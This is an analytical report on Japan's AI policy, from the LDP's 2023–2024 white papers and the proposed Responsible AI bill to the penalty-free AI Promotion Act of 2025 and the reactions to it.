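# The LDP's 2025 AI policy and Japan's aim to be the "most AI-friendly country"

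## The 2023 and 2024 white papers: a slogan and a proposal for binding rules

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, has published proposals on artificial intelligence since 2023. In April 2024 it called on Japan to become "the world's most AI-friendly country" (世界一AIフレンドリーな国) and, in the same document, asked the government for a binding law on the riskiest AI models. The AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed in May 2025, instead supports the development and use of AI and carries no penalties.

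The LDP makes its requests in white papers. Unlike the government policy statements that usually carry that name, these are party documents and bind nobody. Each sets out the party's view of a subject and lists requests, many of them addressed to the government. The requests often become policy because the LDP leads the government. *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the party's AI white paper of May 2026, lists a government AI council, large purchases of computing power, guidelines for business and the AI Promotion Act among the results of the party's earlier proposals. The claim about the Act is somewhat overstated, because the party had asked in 2024 for legal duties on developers.

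The Digital Society Headquarters (デジタル社会推進本部) publishes the AI white papers. It belongs to the party's Policy Research Council and is listed under it on the cover of the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), a broader proposal on digital policy. The headquarters' AI Project Team wrote the 2023 and 2024 papers. The party launched the team in January 2023 under Masaaki Taira, a member of the lower house, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a law firm's newsletter.

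### The first white paper and the government's response

The AI Project Team completed its first white paper in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Its subtitle referred to a national strategy for a new era of AI. The team asked for a central body to direct AI policy and a stronger base for developing AI in Japan, and included a section on a new approach to AI regulation. The party later summarized that section as a call to study legal regulation, which was well short of a request for a law. Taira handed the paper to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May, according to a party news item reposted in nishio's *AI web3 White Paper*.

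Two days later the government's new AI Strategy Council held its first meeting, which Kishida attended and the University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo chaired, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). The government also began to secure computing power and training data for Japanese developers. The party has called its first paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI and says the government carried out most of it. The sequence of events fits that account, but ChatGPT was spreading in the same months and Japan held the chair of the G7, so the government also had its own reasons to act.

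Kishida used the G7 chair to start the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on common international guidelines for advanced AI systems. Leaders took up the proposal at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and by December the G7 had endorsed a framework with guiding principles and a code of conduct. The framework lets each country decide whether to put the code into law or rely on self-regulation. Japan chose guidelines, and in April 2024 its communications and industry ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which ask companies to voluntarily assess and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

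Guidelines of this sort are soft law, which the government expects businesses to follow but cannot enforce. Hard law consists of enforceable duties set out in a statute. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes Japan's preference for soft law partly to a public that is less anxious about future AI systems than Western publics are. Preventive statutes are also hard to enact in Japan, and officials can revise guidelines faster than the Diet can amend a law. The paper acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious actors ignore them. According to the paper, soft law may work in Japan because most Japanese businesses customarily comply with what the government asks. Developers in California or in countries outside the G7 have no such custom,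 and the proposal for binding rules grew out of that problem.

The LDP turned to AI safety before legislation. On 14 December 2023 its Digital Society Headquarters issued *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言*, an urgent proposal on AI safety. It praised the government's work on international rules but warned that other countries were already moving from making rules to putting safety into practice, citing Britain's AI safety summit in November and the new British and American safety institutes. In December Kishida gave instructions for a Japanese counterpart, and in February 2024 the government founded the AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) to develop methods for evaluating AI safety. The party credits its own proposal for the institute's creation, while the Cabinet Office traces it to the British summit and Kishida's instructions.

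### What "most AI-friendly" meant in April 2024

The slogan was the subtitle of the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024*, which the AI Project Team published on 11 April 2024 after 33 meetings and exchanges with more than 80 experts. The experts included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who spoke on government policy for advanced AI systems. The team defined the most AI-friendly country as the one with the greatest understanding of AI, where AI is easiest to research, develop and deploy. The Japanese phrase for this understanding (理解がある) suggests sympathy as well as knowledge. The team wanted Japan to minimise the risks to its people and maximise the benefits.

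Half of the strategy was industrial policy. The team wanted more computing power for a wide range of developers, a scheme to open government data to AI training, a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer that could also handle AI work, financial support for data centres, and enough electricity to run them. It also proposed tax relief for AI software and a chief AI officer in a broad range of organisations.

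The other half concerned safety, and the party insisted that the two halves "complement each other". Some Japanese organisations said they did not use AI because they did not know what it could do for them or had nobody to introduce it. Others feared the risks or worried about breaking a rule. The party argued that clear rules and a safe environment would remove these fears, so that more organisations would use AI, which would supply data and show developers what customers need. The team wrote that regulation is not opposed to innovation. The Cabinet Office took the same view in a paper for the AI Strategy Council, calling suitable "guardrails" necessary for innovation. The reasoning holds for rules that settle a doubt, such as how copyright or privacy law applies to AI. It is less obvious that it holds for costly duties on the developers of the largest models, and the white paper offers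 no evidence on that point.

The team listed dangers including false outputs, cyberattacks, fraud with fake video, malfunctions in finance, medicine and transport, job losses and dependence on AI. It added, in one sentence, that experts around the world were already warning that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities, with possibly destructive results. None of the requests that follow explicitly addresses loss of control, and in the paper's next paragraph the team cautioned that worry about risk must not make people hesitate to develop or use AI.

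The team's default was voluntary action under the AI Guidelines for Business, because a rigid system would fall behind a fast-changing technology. It also wanted "minimum necessary" hard law, and called the combination a flexible, multi-layered approach. The team called for hard law more firmly in some places than in others. In the opening chapter, it wrote only that Japan needs to consider a minimal legal response to AI with extremely large risks. In the chapter on safety, it wrote that minimal legal duties on safety and transparency are necessary, and it formally asked the government to establish a minimum legal framework for such models.

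### The Responsible AI bill

The law the team had in mind already existed in outline. Five outside experts had volunteered for a working group of the AI Project Team: the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. On 16 February 2024 they presented a tentative "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Okada already sat on the government's AI Strategy Council. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) shows that Tonomura and Ikegai had joined the government's AI Policy Study Group by August. The idea therefore had informed advocates close to the officials who would decide on it.

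Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024) began the slides for that presentation, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, with AI rules in other countries. The European Union had agreed on its AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. China had rules for generative AI in force. For the United States, they cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which they acknowledged bound only federal agencies, and a draft rule that would make cloud providers report on the training of powerful models. Of the four, only Japan relied mainly on guidelines.

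They then described two ways this could hurt Japan. In the first, a large American company voluntarily shares information with Tokyo in normal times. When something goes wrong, it responds first to the American and European regulators who have legal powers over it, and the Japanese government gets less information, and gets it later, while the damage spreads. In the second, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers its model in Japan. The government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so it cannot assess the risk.

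Both scenarios concern the government's access to information more than any particular harm from AI. CSIS's less flattering interpretation is that the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. The two readings are compatible, and under either one, the case for a Japanese law depended heavily on the expectation that the United States and the European Union would have laws too.

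The outline opens with measures to promote AI: partnerships between government and industry, subsidies for research, training and recruitment of specialists, and a stronger Japan AISI. Its regulations would apply only to "specified AI foundation model developers". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and the state would designate developers whose models reached a certain scale and served certain purposes. Small models and startups were not the target, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute. The outline leaves open how to measure scale, but lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the quantity of training data as candidates. It also leaves open whether the state should designate developers on its own initiative or have them notify it first, and whether the law should cover only models that power services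 offered in Japan.

A designated developer would have to set up internal systems for seven things:

- testing by its own staff and by outsiders, including simulated attacks, for AI in especially high-risk areas;
- sharing information about risks with other companies and the government;
- investing in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned;
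- detection and reporting of weaknesses by third parties;
- a way of telling users when generative AI is in use;
- publishing the model's capabilities and limits;
- research on the risks that AI poses to society.

The bill took these from the eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government in 2023. It left out the eighth, a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The bill would have turned existing promises into duties, and the main change for the companies that had made them would have been that someone could check whether they complied.

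The statute would state the duties only in general terms. Companies or their industry associations would write and publish the detailed standards, such as how often to run tests. Lawyers call this co-regulation, and the drafters cited Japan's existing law on transparency in digital platforms as a model. Leaving technical detail out of the statute keeps it from soon going out of date. It also gives the regulated companies a large say in how demanding the rules are, and the drafters listed as unresolved whether other interested parties should help write them.

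Developers would report regularly on their compliance to the state or a third body such as Japan AISI. The state would review the reports, hear outside opinion, publish its assessment and, in certain cases, call for corrections. If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further reports and inspect its premises.

The proposal backed this with administrative fines and criminal penalties but left the amounts and triggers for later. One slide attached sanctions to breaches of the reporting duty or of an order, while the summary referred more broadly to breaches of "duties or orders". Under the narrower version, a developer that skipped its safety tests would face no fine until it also failed to report or defied an order. Neither version would allow the state to ban a model outright because of what it does.

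Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* described a plan for a law that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. BSA, a software industry group, submitted recommendations on the draft in *Japan* (2024) on the day the party's white paper appeared.

The party attached the outline to that white paper but did not adopt it. It asked the government to draw on the draft's ideas to build a minimum legal framework, only for AI models with extremely high risks. It left the government to study and decide which models to cover and what duties to impose, while tracking developments abroad and in the Hiroshima AI Process. Everything else would stay under voluntary guidelines or existing sector laws, which the government was to review in fields such as medicine, finance and automated driving. The party did not specify a threshold, regulator or deadline.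 Officials took up the idea. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka writes that the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team also recommended new rules for large foundation models in May 2024, nine months before a government report took a different course.

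## How promotion came first, from mid-2024 to May 2025

In July 2024 the government set up the AI Policy Study Group to advise on rules for AI, including whether Japan needed a law. The group worked under the AI Strategy Council, and Yutaka Matsuo chaired both. Its 14 members included lawyers, academics, employees of Fujitsu, NEC and the telecoms company NTT, and one representative of a consumer organisation.

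### The hearings

Kishida laid down four principles at the first meeting, on 2 August. Policy should both reduce risk and promote innovation, keep up with changes in technology and business, fit international rules, and cover the government's own buying and use of AI. Guidelines would remain the basis of policy, with further measures in proportion to the risk. This allowed for the law the LDP had requested in April, but Kishida left open whether any law was needed.

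The Cabinet Office's minutes, which don't name the speakers, show that the members were divided. One suggested that developers of AI models report to the state regularly on how they manage risk, and again after any serious incident. This proposal resembled the Responsible AI bill, although the member wanted any new law to be restrained. Another had explained Japan's guidelines to foreign companies and said they changed the subject when they heard there were no penalties. This member thought Japan might need legal force to get information from them, but worried about hard law's effect on the country's competitiveness. Someone else warned that developers would have no reason to work in Japan if its rules were stricter than America's.

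Over three sessions in August and September, the Study Group heard from 15 outside people and organisations. Nine were companies: Google, Microsoft, Meta, NTT, the Japanese AI developers ABEJA and Preferred Networks, the education company Benesse, the delivery company Yamato, and Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation. The others were two professors, a lawyer, the city of Kobe, a research network, and a technical standards committee. No consumer or civil liberties group gave evidence, so arguing for consumers was left largely to the one member who represented them.

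The group did not meet again for more than three months. In that time, Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida as prime minister, the LDP lost its majority in a general election, and Americans elected Donald Trump president again. Masaaki Taira, who had led the party's AI Project Team, became digital minister.

The Study Group discussed a draft report at 8:30 a.m. on 26 December. By 10:30 a joint meeting with the AI Strategy Council had approved it and Ishiba had told ministers to prepare a bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

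### The Interim Report

The two bodies issued the final version on 4 February 2025 as *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the Interim Report. It mainly recommends that the government generally respect the autonomy of businesses and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to work. It also recommends that ministries apply existing laws first and use guidelines for much of the rest. The Study Group did not explain how to establish that voluntary efforts had failed, which leaves much of that judgment to the government of the day.

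The group argued for avoiding penalties. Penalties let officials enforce a rule, but they can hold back the field they apply to, and lawmakers need time to define exactly who is covered. The group said guidelines do less harm to innovation but depend on companies' goodwill. It also identified a middle course, a law that states duties without punishing breaches. It expected such a law to have some effect on both Japanese and foreign companies simply because the duties would be in a statute.

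The group added that Japanese companies take compliance very seriously, so a new regulation could make them more cautious than necessary about new research and services. The CSIS paper on norms used the same attitude to compliance to explain why guidelines work in Japan. The argument has some force against broad rules for every business that uses AI, but less against a law that covers only the largest models, since foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, as the Study Group noted.

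A table in the report matches 14 risks with the main laws that already apply to them. It lists only the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures for the risk that a person becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI system and commits suicide. It lists no existing law for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, and the group did not propose one. The group also left the risk of AI being used for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the ministries responsible for security.

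The legal duties that the LDP requested in 2024 would have mattered most for risks like these. The government AI strategy team's May 2024 paper also had a section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, a category that the Interim Report doesn't include. Under the report's approach, government guidelines would cover large general-purpose models along with other AI, and the state would encourage companies to follow those guidelines.

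The Study Group recommended a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information. The government could also investigate serious incidents, advise the companies involved and inform the public. This responds to the worry about foreign models behind the Responsible AI bill. However, a company that refused to cooperate would face no sanction. The August story about foreign companies losing interest is a reason to doubt that requests will be enough, though it is only one member's account.

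Three of the bill's drafters, Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, attended the joint meetings in December and February, where the members approved the text without objection. The three may have changed their minds or accepted a weaker law as a start. The Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records that at the Study Group's own December meeting, one member argued that penalties in a first law would leave everyone preoccupied with the details of each duty. The member thought it better to begin flexibly and consider the next stage once the system was running. Someone at the meeting also said that hard law makes a large difference to foreign companies.

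The public had four weeks to comment on the draft. The secretariat counted 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. About three-quarters of the individuals' comments dealt with subjects such as false information and regulation. The organisations mostly wanted government inquiries and certification schemes not to become excessive, and Japan's rules to stay consistent with those abroad. Officials added some material, including a note that some countries require labels on AI-generated content. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), they told the members that none of the changes affected the substance.

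The bill closely followed the Interim Report. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge, later told the AI Strategy Council that the government had based the bill on the report, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). In an early outline, officials had already titled it a bill to promote the research, development and use of AI, though the proposed AI headquarters still had only a provisional name. The bill's first principle was to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make the industry more competitive. The second was coordination from basic research to use, and the third was transparency and proper conduct.

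### The government's figures

The Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the bill in a one-page outline: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many Japanese were uneasy about it.

| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $0.7 billion | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | not given |
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
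| Businesses using generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| Believe current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| Believe AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

The investment figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked Japan 12th in the world. Britain, with a smaller economy, attracted more than five times as much. The figures on use come from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper on information and communications, and those on opinion come from a survey by the accounting firm KPMG of about 17,000 people in 17 countries. Japan had the strongest demand for regulation among the few countries listed in the outline, but it was in the middle of all 17, as the Study Group acknowledged. Japan's 13 percent, however, was the lowest of the 17.

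The government argued that people who do not trust AI will not use it, so a law that makes AI safer should also increase its use. Business groups shared this view. In its *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟) called for rules that would encourage innovation and said it was urgent to remove companies' worries about problems such as the unstable quality of AI.

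One survey in the Interim Report bears directly on the link. Its 620 respondents, who had no clear wish to use generative AI, said what would change their minds. The three most popular answers were a system for monitoring and auditing AI use, a way of separating facts from falsehoods, and rules on privacy and data leaks. This gives the government's reading some support, but only 22 percent chose each answer. Two of the three answers also concern oversight or regulation, so they fit equally well with the rival reading that the public was asking for binding rules.

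A larger survey in the same report supports that rival reading. When researchers asked 4,000 people what they wanted from the government, the most common answer, at 66 percent, was stronger legal measures against the misuse of AI and AI-related crime. These respondents were considering fraud and similar offences, which a law on the developers of the largest models would address only indirectly. The KPMG question on regulation, at least as the government presented it, did not distinguish between binding and voluntary rules. The surveys therefore do not show a public mandate for the Responsible AI bill. They also give little support for leaving out penalties, because no question in the government's selection found people asking for lighter regulation.

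The figures also don't show that binding rules discourage use. China had rules for generative AI in force and Germany was about to come under the EU's AI Act, yet people and businesses in both countries used generative AI far more than those in Japan, which had no general AI law. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little about the effect of regulation. It supports the spending, computing power and training in the government's plans better than it supports the absence of duties on developers.

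### Why the government changed course

The people involved mostly explained the lighter approach by the speed of the technology and the need to compete. At the December joint meeting, Matsuo said the aim was to take essential measures while avoiding excessive regulation that would hamper innovation. He later said that framing the issue as a choice between hard and soft law was too simple, since the plan gave the government some power to investigate and could adapt as AI changed.

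A member who spoke for business praised the draft for taking companies into account. The member wanted hard law to be considered industry by industry, where existing rules left gaps, and asked the government to set goals and let industry write the detail. The Responsible AI bill had divided the work in much the same way, so business did not reject everything in it. Someone at the same meeting called for strict legal regulation of AI fraud against consumers. Business got more of what it wanted, but its approval of the finished draft does not prove that business caused the change.

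Hiroki Habuka of CSIS explains the shift toward promotion mainly by events outside the Study Group. He cites Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, growing doubts in Europe about the AI Act, the LDP's loss of its majority, and the difficulty of assessing how safe advanced models are. These are Habuka's inferences, and the dates support some better than others.

Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, more than three weeks after the two bodies had approved their draft, so the repeal cannot explain the draft. Officials said the later edits changed nothing of substance. Trump's election in November could have influenced the draft, because he had promised the repeal during the campaign. The election is not mentioned in the minutes of the December meetings, but these are summaries and officials may have discussed it elsewhere. In February, a member who supported the report on behalf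 of business referred to the changing situation in the United States but said that the need to manage risk and use AI actively had not changed.

The Paris AI summit opened on 10 February, six days after the final report, so it came too late to influence the recommendations, though it might have reassured the officials drafting the bill. Mario Draghi's report on EU competitiveness, which warned that regulation was holding back innovation, came out in September 2024, early enough to influence the recommendations, but Ursula von der Leyen's promise in Paris to cut bureaucracy came after the Japanese decision. In December the members were still discussing the AI Act as the strictest standard, which companies had to meet anyway. One member hoped that a Japanese alternative would attract AI companies from abroad.

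The lost majority is a plausible reason for caution, since the government now needed opposition votes to pass any bill. But Habuka does not show that opposition parties would have resisted a stricter AI law, and the surveys the government cited suggest that one might have been popular. The documents better support the difficulty of assessing models as a reason for caution. A law on the riskiest models needs some way to identify them, and neither the LDP nor the volunteers had settled on one. The EU and Biden's order had relied on the amount of computation used in training. The Study Group noted that developers were now producing powerful models without great scale, and said the choice of criteria needed more study. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon provided a famous example, but Habuka points out that the draft was already public by then.

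The best-supported explanation is that the turn toward promotion began in Japan, before Trump's victory. Kishida had made guidelines the basis of AI policy in August, and members were already worried about competing with the United States while Biden was president. Trump's election probably weakened the case for a binding law further, because the argument for the Responsible AI bill had relied partly on the prospect of regulation abroad. It is less clear whether a law on the riskiest models would have survived if Trump had lost.

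The government left room to revise its choice. The Interim Report recommends further study of the rules after the first measures are in place. During a dispute over DeepSeek's answers about the Senkaku Islands, Ishiba told the Diet that the planned law would allow administrative guidance first and stronger measures if guidance was not enough, according to Habuka.

### What the LDP published in 2025

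The LDP appears to have published no separate AI white paper in 2025. Its Digital Society Headquarters included AI in "Digital Nippon 2025", a broader proposal on digital policy, which it presented to Taira on 20 May. The Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) describes the proposal as a call to restart the digitalisation of society, with themes including data strategy, AI adoption and the training of specialists. The notice mentions neither a law on the riskiest models nor penalties for developers. It is too short to show that the party had dropped these ideas, but its emphasis is clearly on getting AI into use.

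Taira's statements as a minister suggest that the party's position had changed. In December he cited the AI Project Team's vision of the world's most AI-friendly country, and in February he called it an unshakeable basic stance. He also repeated a formula from the party's summary of its 2024 white paper, to minimise risk and maximise benefit. The summary had paired this formula with guidelines and "minimum necessary" hard law, but Taira did not mention the hard law.

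The government's bill was already before the Diet when Taira received "Digital Nippon 2025", and the Diet passed the bill the following week. The Liberal Democratic Party returned to the subject at length a year later in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026).

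## The AI Promotion Act and the reactions to it

The government's bill passed easily, although the LDP and its partner Komeito had lost their majority in the lower house. Two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin no Kai, also voted for it in the lower house's Cabinet Committee on 18 April 2025, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it. The Constitutional Democrats and Ishin supported the bill again when the upper house enacted it on 28 May, according to Jiji Press in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025). Most of the Act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September.

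### What the Act provides

Most of the Act's 28 articles give tasks to the state. The Act aims to improve people's lives and the economy by promoting AI research, development and use in a comprehensive and systematic way (Article 1; English text in Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, 2025). Article 3 sets out the Act's principles, and its fourth paragraph lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of improper development or use. The paragraph calls for transparency and other necessary measures. It does not mention people losing control of AI, a danger that the LDP had listed in 2024.

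*日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) pointed out that Article 7 is effectively the only article addressed to companies. It covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or uses AI in business. These businesses are "to endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Commentators disagree about how much "must cooperate" requires. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* treats it as a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts. Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) reported that the government can require businesses to cooperate in investigations. The wording supports Kyodo's reading, but a company that refuses faces no penalty under either reading.

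Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, and it did so in December 2025. Under Article 16, the state gathers information on AI trends, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and considers countermeasures. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Press reports described this as a power to investigate, but Article 16 does not expressly allow officials to enter premises, seize documents or order a company to withdraw a model.

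Officials might still pressure a company by naming it publicly. In January 2025 Jiji reported that the government planned to make it possible to publish the names of malicious AI businesses, but not to impose penalties, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary. The Future of Privacy Forum considers such "name and shame" enforcement likely and potentially powerful, because Japanese companies value their reputations highly. The Act does not explicitly provide for it, so officials would have to rely on the general wording of Article 16. It would also work best on companies that care about their standing in Japan, and there was concern that some foreign developers might not.

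Articles 19 to 24 create the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all other ministers belong to. The Headquarters drafts the national AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet then adopts and publishes (Article 18). It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public bodies and, where particularly necessary, ask anyone else for cooperation (Article 25). A supplementary article requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and make any changes it finds necessary, but sets no date for the review.

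The Act contains no fines and does not require developers to get a licence or register their models. It has no separate category for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and places no specific duty on their developers to test them, report incidents or protect the model weights. Article 7 applies to these developers as it does to a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers.

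### A model released without adequate testing

Suppose a foreign company offers a powerful model in Japan without properly testing whether it helps people carry out cyberattacks. A criminal then uses it to disable a hospital's computers, and patients come to harm.

The company broke no specific rule in the Act by skipping the tests. Under government guidelines, developers should assess and reduce risks, and officials who heard about the release could have asked what testing the company had done. Article 7 would have required the company to cooperate. If it had sent a vague answer or none, officials could have repeated the request, given advice or perhaps warned the public.

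After the attack, the state could investigate, advise the company to restrict the model, and tell other hospitals how to protect themselves. The Headquarters could coordinate the ministries' response, but the Act gives nobody a clear power to order the model off the market.

Much of the legal response would have to rely on other laws. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill presented the Act as an addition to the Criminal Code and the laws governing particular industries. Police could pursue the attacker under criminal law. The developer could also face penalties if it had broken an existing law, such as those on personal information, copyright or safety, as Hiroki Habuka explains in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. Inadequate testing of a general-purpose model does not clearly break any of these laws. The hospital or its patients might sue, but it is uncertain who would be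 liable. In *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), Keita Nakayama, a legal scholar at Waseda University, criticises the Act for providing no general framework for dividing responsibility among developers, other businesses and owners.

Under the Responsible AI bill of 2024, the state could have acted earlier if it had designated the company as a developer of a large model. The company would have had to set up a system for testing and report regularly on its compliance, so officials might have noticed the problem before the attack. After the attack, officials could have demanded further reports and inspected the company's premises, and the company could have faced penalties if it did not report or obey an order.

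This would not have guaranteed a better outcome. A new company might have escaped designation, and Japanese officials would have struggled to inspect an office abroad. The bill also gave the state no power to ban a model outright. Its main advantage was that the state could have dealt with poor safety practices before anyone was hurt.

### Foreign developers and the question of penalties

Many of the objections to the Act predate it and come from the public consultation on the draft Interim Report, the basis of the bill. The government published the main comments with its replies in *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025).

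Japanese companies were among those most concerned about foreign developers. The telecoms and technology group SoftBank warned that some foreign developers would weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and push into grey areas. It argued that these developers could drive domestic AI companies out of business if Japan ignored the problem, and it wanted the same regulation for domestic and foreign companies. JEITA, the electronics industry association, suggested that the rules apply to companies overseas, as Japan's personal information law already does. The Japan Association of New Economy (a business federation), Fujitsu and an association of consumer advisers also wanted any system to cover foreign companies.

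The government told all of them that it had noted their views, which it expected to inform future policy. It gave fuller answers in the Interim Report, which expected statutory duties to have some effect even without penalties, and in the Diet, where Ishiba assured members that stronger measures could follow. Neither answer explains how officials would get information quickly from an uncooperative company during an incident. Article 7 does not distinguish between Japanese and foreign businesses, so it meets the request for equal treatment on paper. But a duty without penalties has more effect on companies that already tend to follow official requests.

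JEITA also questioned the claim that heavy regulation was unnecessary because Japanese companies respect the law. It argued that the habits of Japanese companies were a poor basis for policy because so much of the country's generative AI comes from abroad. It added that many foreign companies have higher ethical standards than Japanese ones. The government again said only that it had noted the comment.

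In a supplementary resolution on the bill in April 2025, the Cabinet Committee of the Diet's lower house asked the government to study effective measures against businesses that ignore guidance on matters that could pose serious risks. The upper house's committee, in its own resolution of 27 May, expanded the request to cover foreign businesses as well as those that ignore guidance, and called for more international cooperation. Both committees also asked the government to consider regulation proportionate to risk if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

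Such resolutions do not bind the government, and these two also warned it against placing excessive burdens on companies during investigations. But they show that the committees doubted that guidance would be enough, even as they approved a law that relied on it. They are also evidence against the theory that the loss of the LDP's majority forced the government to accept a lighter law, since the committees asked it to look into stronger measures. The Miami Herald reported that an LDP panel took up the same weakness in the law in April 2026.

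### Other objections in Japan

Business groups mostly opposed penalties. The Japan Association of New Economy argued that penalties could discourage research and innovation, and that legal duties and responsibilities should make the system effective instead. It wanted soft law with "minimum necessary" hard law, almost the same formula as in the LDP's 2024 white paper, but did not count penalties as part of that minimum. Startups worried that excessive reporting would use up their limited resources. A group of finance companies that use data wanted regulation to respect businesses' autonomy, and asked the government to specify where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work.

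Large foreign companies broadly welcomed the government's approach. Google supported its use of existing laws to avoid excessive regulation, and Microsoft strongly endorsed soft law. Meta was more wary, warning that the result could be unpredictable if Japan invented its own criteria for which models to regulate. It wanted the government to justify any departure from foreign practice. The Act avoids this problem because it has no such criteria.

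Unlike businesses, many individuals argued that existing laws and guidelines were insufficient. They called for regulation with penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data, and watermarks on AI-generated images. The government responded by adding a passage on voluntary guidelines that would encourage developers to reduce improper outputs and disclose information about their systems. It also added examples of AI misuse that criminal law already covers, and pointed out that the report left room to consider rules for AI that could seriously harm people's basic rights.

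Creators objected to the use of their work as training data. NAFCA, an association for anime and film culture, asked the government to recognise people who provide training data as one of the main groups in AI policy, alongside developers, providers and users. It also asked for action against the use of people's voices without consent in pornography or defamation. The government replied that the report already mentioned data providers as a group to keep in mind, and only noted the comment on voices. The newspaper publishers' association, the recording industry association and the music copyright society JASRAC also took part in the consultation.

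The Act did little to settle the creators' complaint. It mentions copyright infringement as a risk but does not change copyright law or require developers to disclose their training data. The upper house committee later asked the government to consider new intellectual property legislation where necessary and to ensure adequate protection for rights holders.

Unusually for an industry group, JEITA argued that any new legislation should focus on risks for which the draft listed no existing law, such as harmful interactions between people and AI and loss of control of artificial general intelligence. At the suggestion of a member of the public, the government listed the suicide prevention law under harmful interactions, but the Act did not address loss of control.

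Fujitsu, NEC and the association of consumer advisers had representatives on the AI Policy Study Group who helped to shape the draft. The three organizations' comments on it show that they did not fully agree with it, but they had more influence than the creators, who had no comparable representative.

Legal professionals were less critical. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association supported the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations is not on the government's list of organisations that commented. In *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (2026), the law firm White & Case told clients that the Act was not a major break with Japan's earlier soft-law policy. One Asia Lawyers Group warned companies against doing nothing, because the guidelines now set out much of what the government expects of them.

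Nakayama welcomed the Act for giving officials a legal basis to act, and expects it to influence laws for particular industries. But he argued that it leaves companies unsure what is legal and what precautions they must take, and that this uncertainty could hold back innovation. This resembles the LDP's argument in 2024 that clear rules would encourage more organisations to use AI. The guidelines of December 2025 may reduce the uncertainty, but they cannot settle who pays when an AI system causes harm. Nakayama's concern that ministries will work separately is less persuasive, since the Act puts every minister on the Headquarters and gives it the job of coordinating them.

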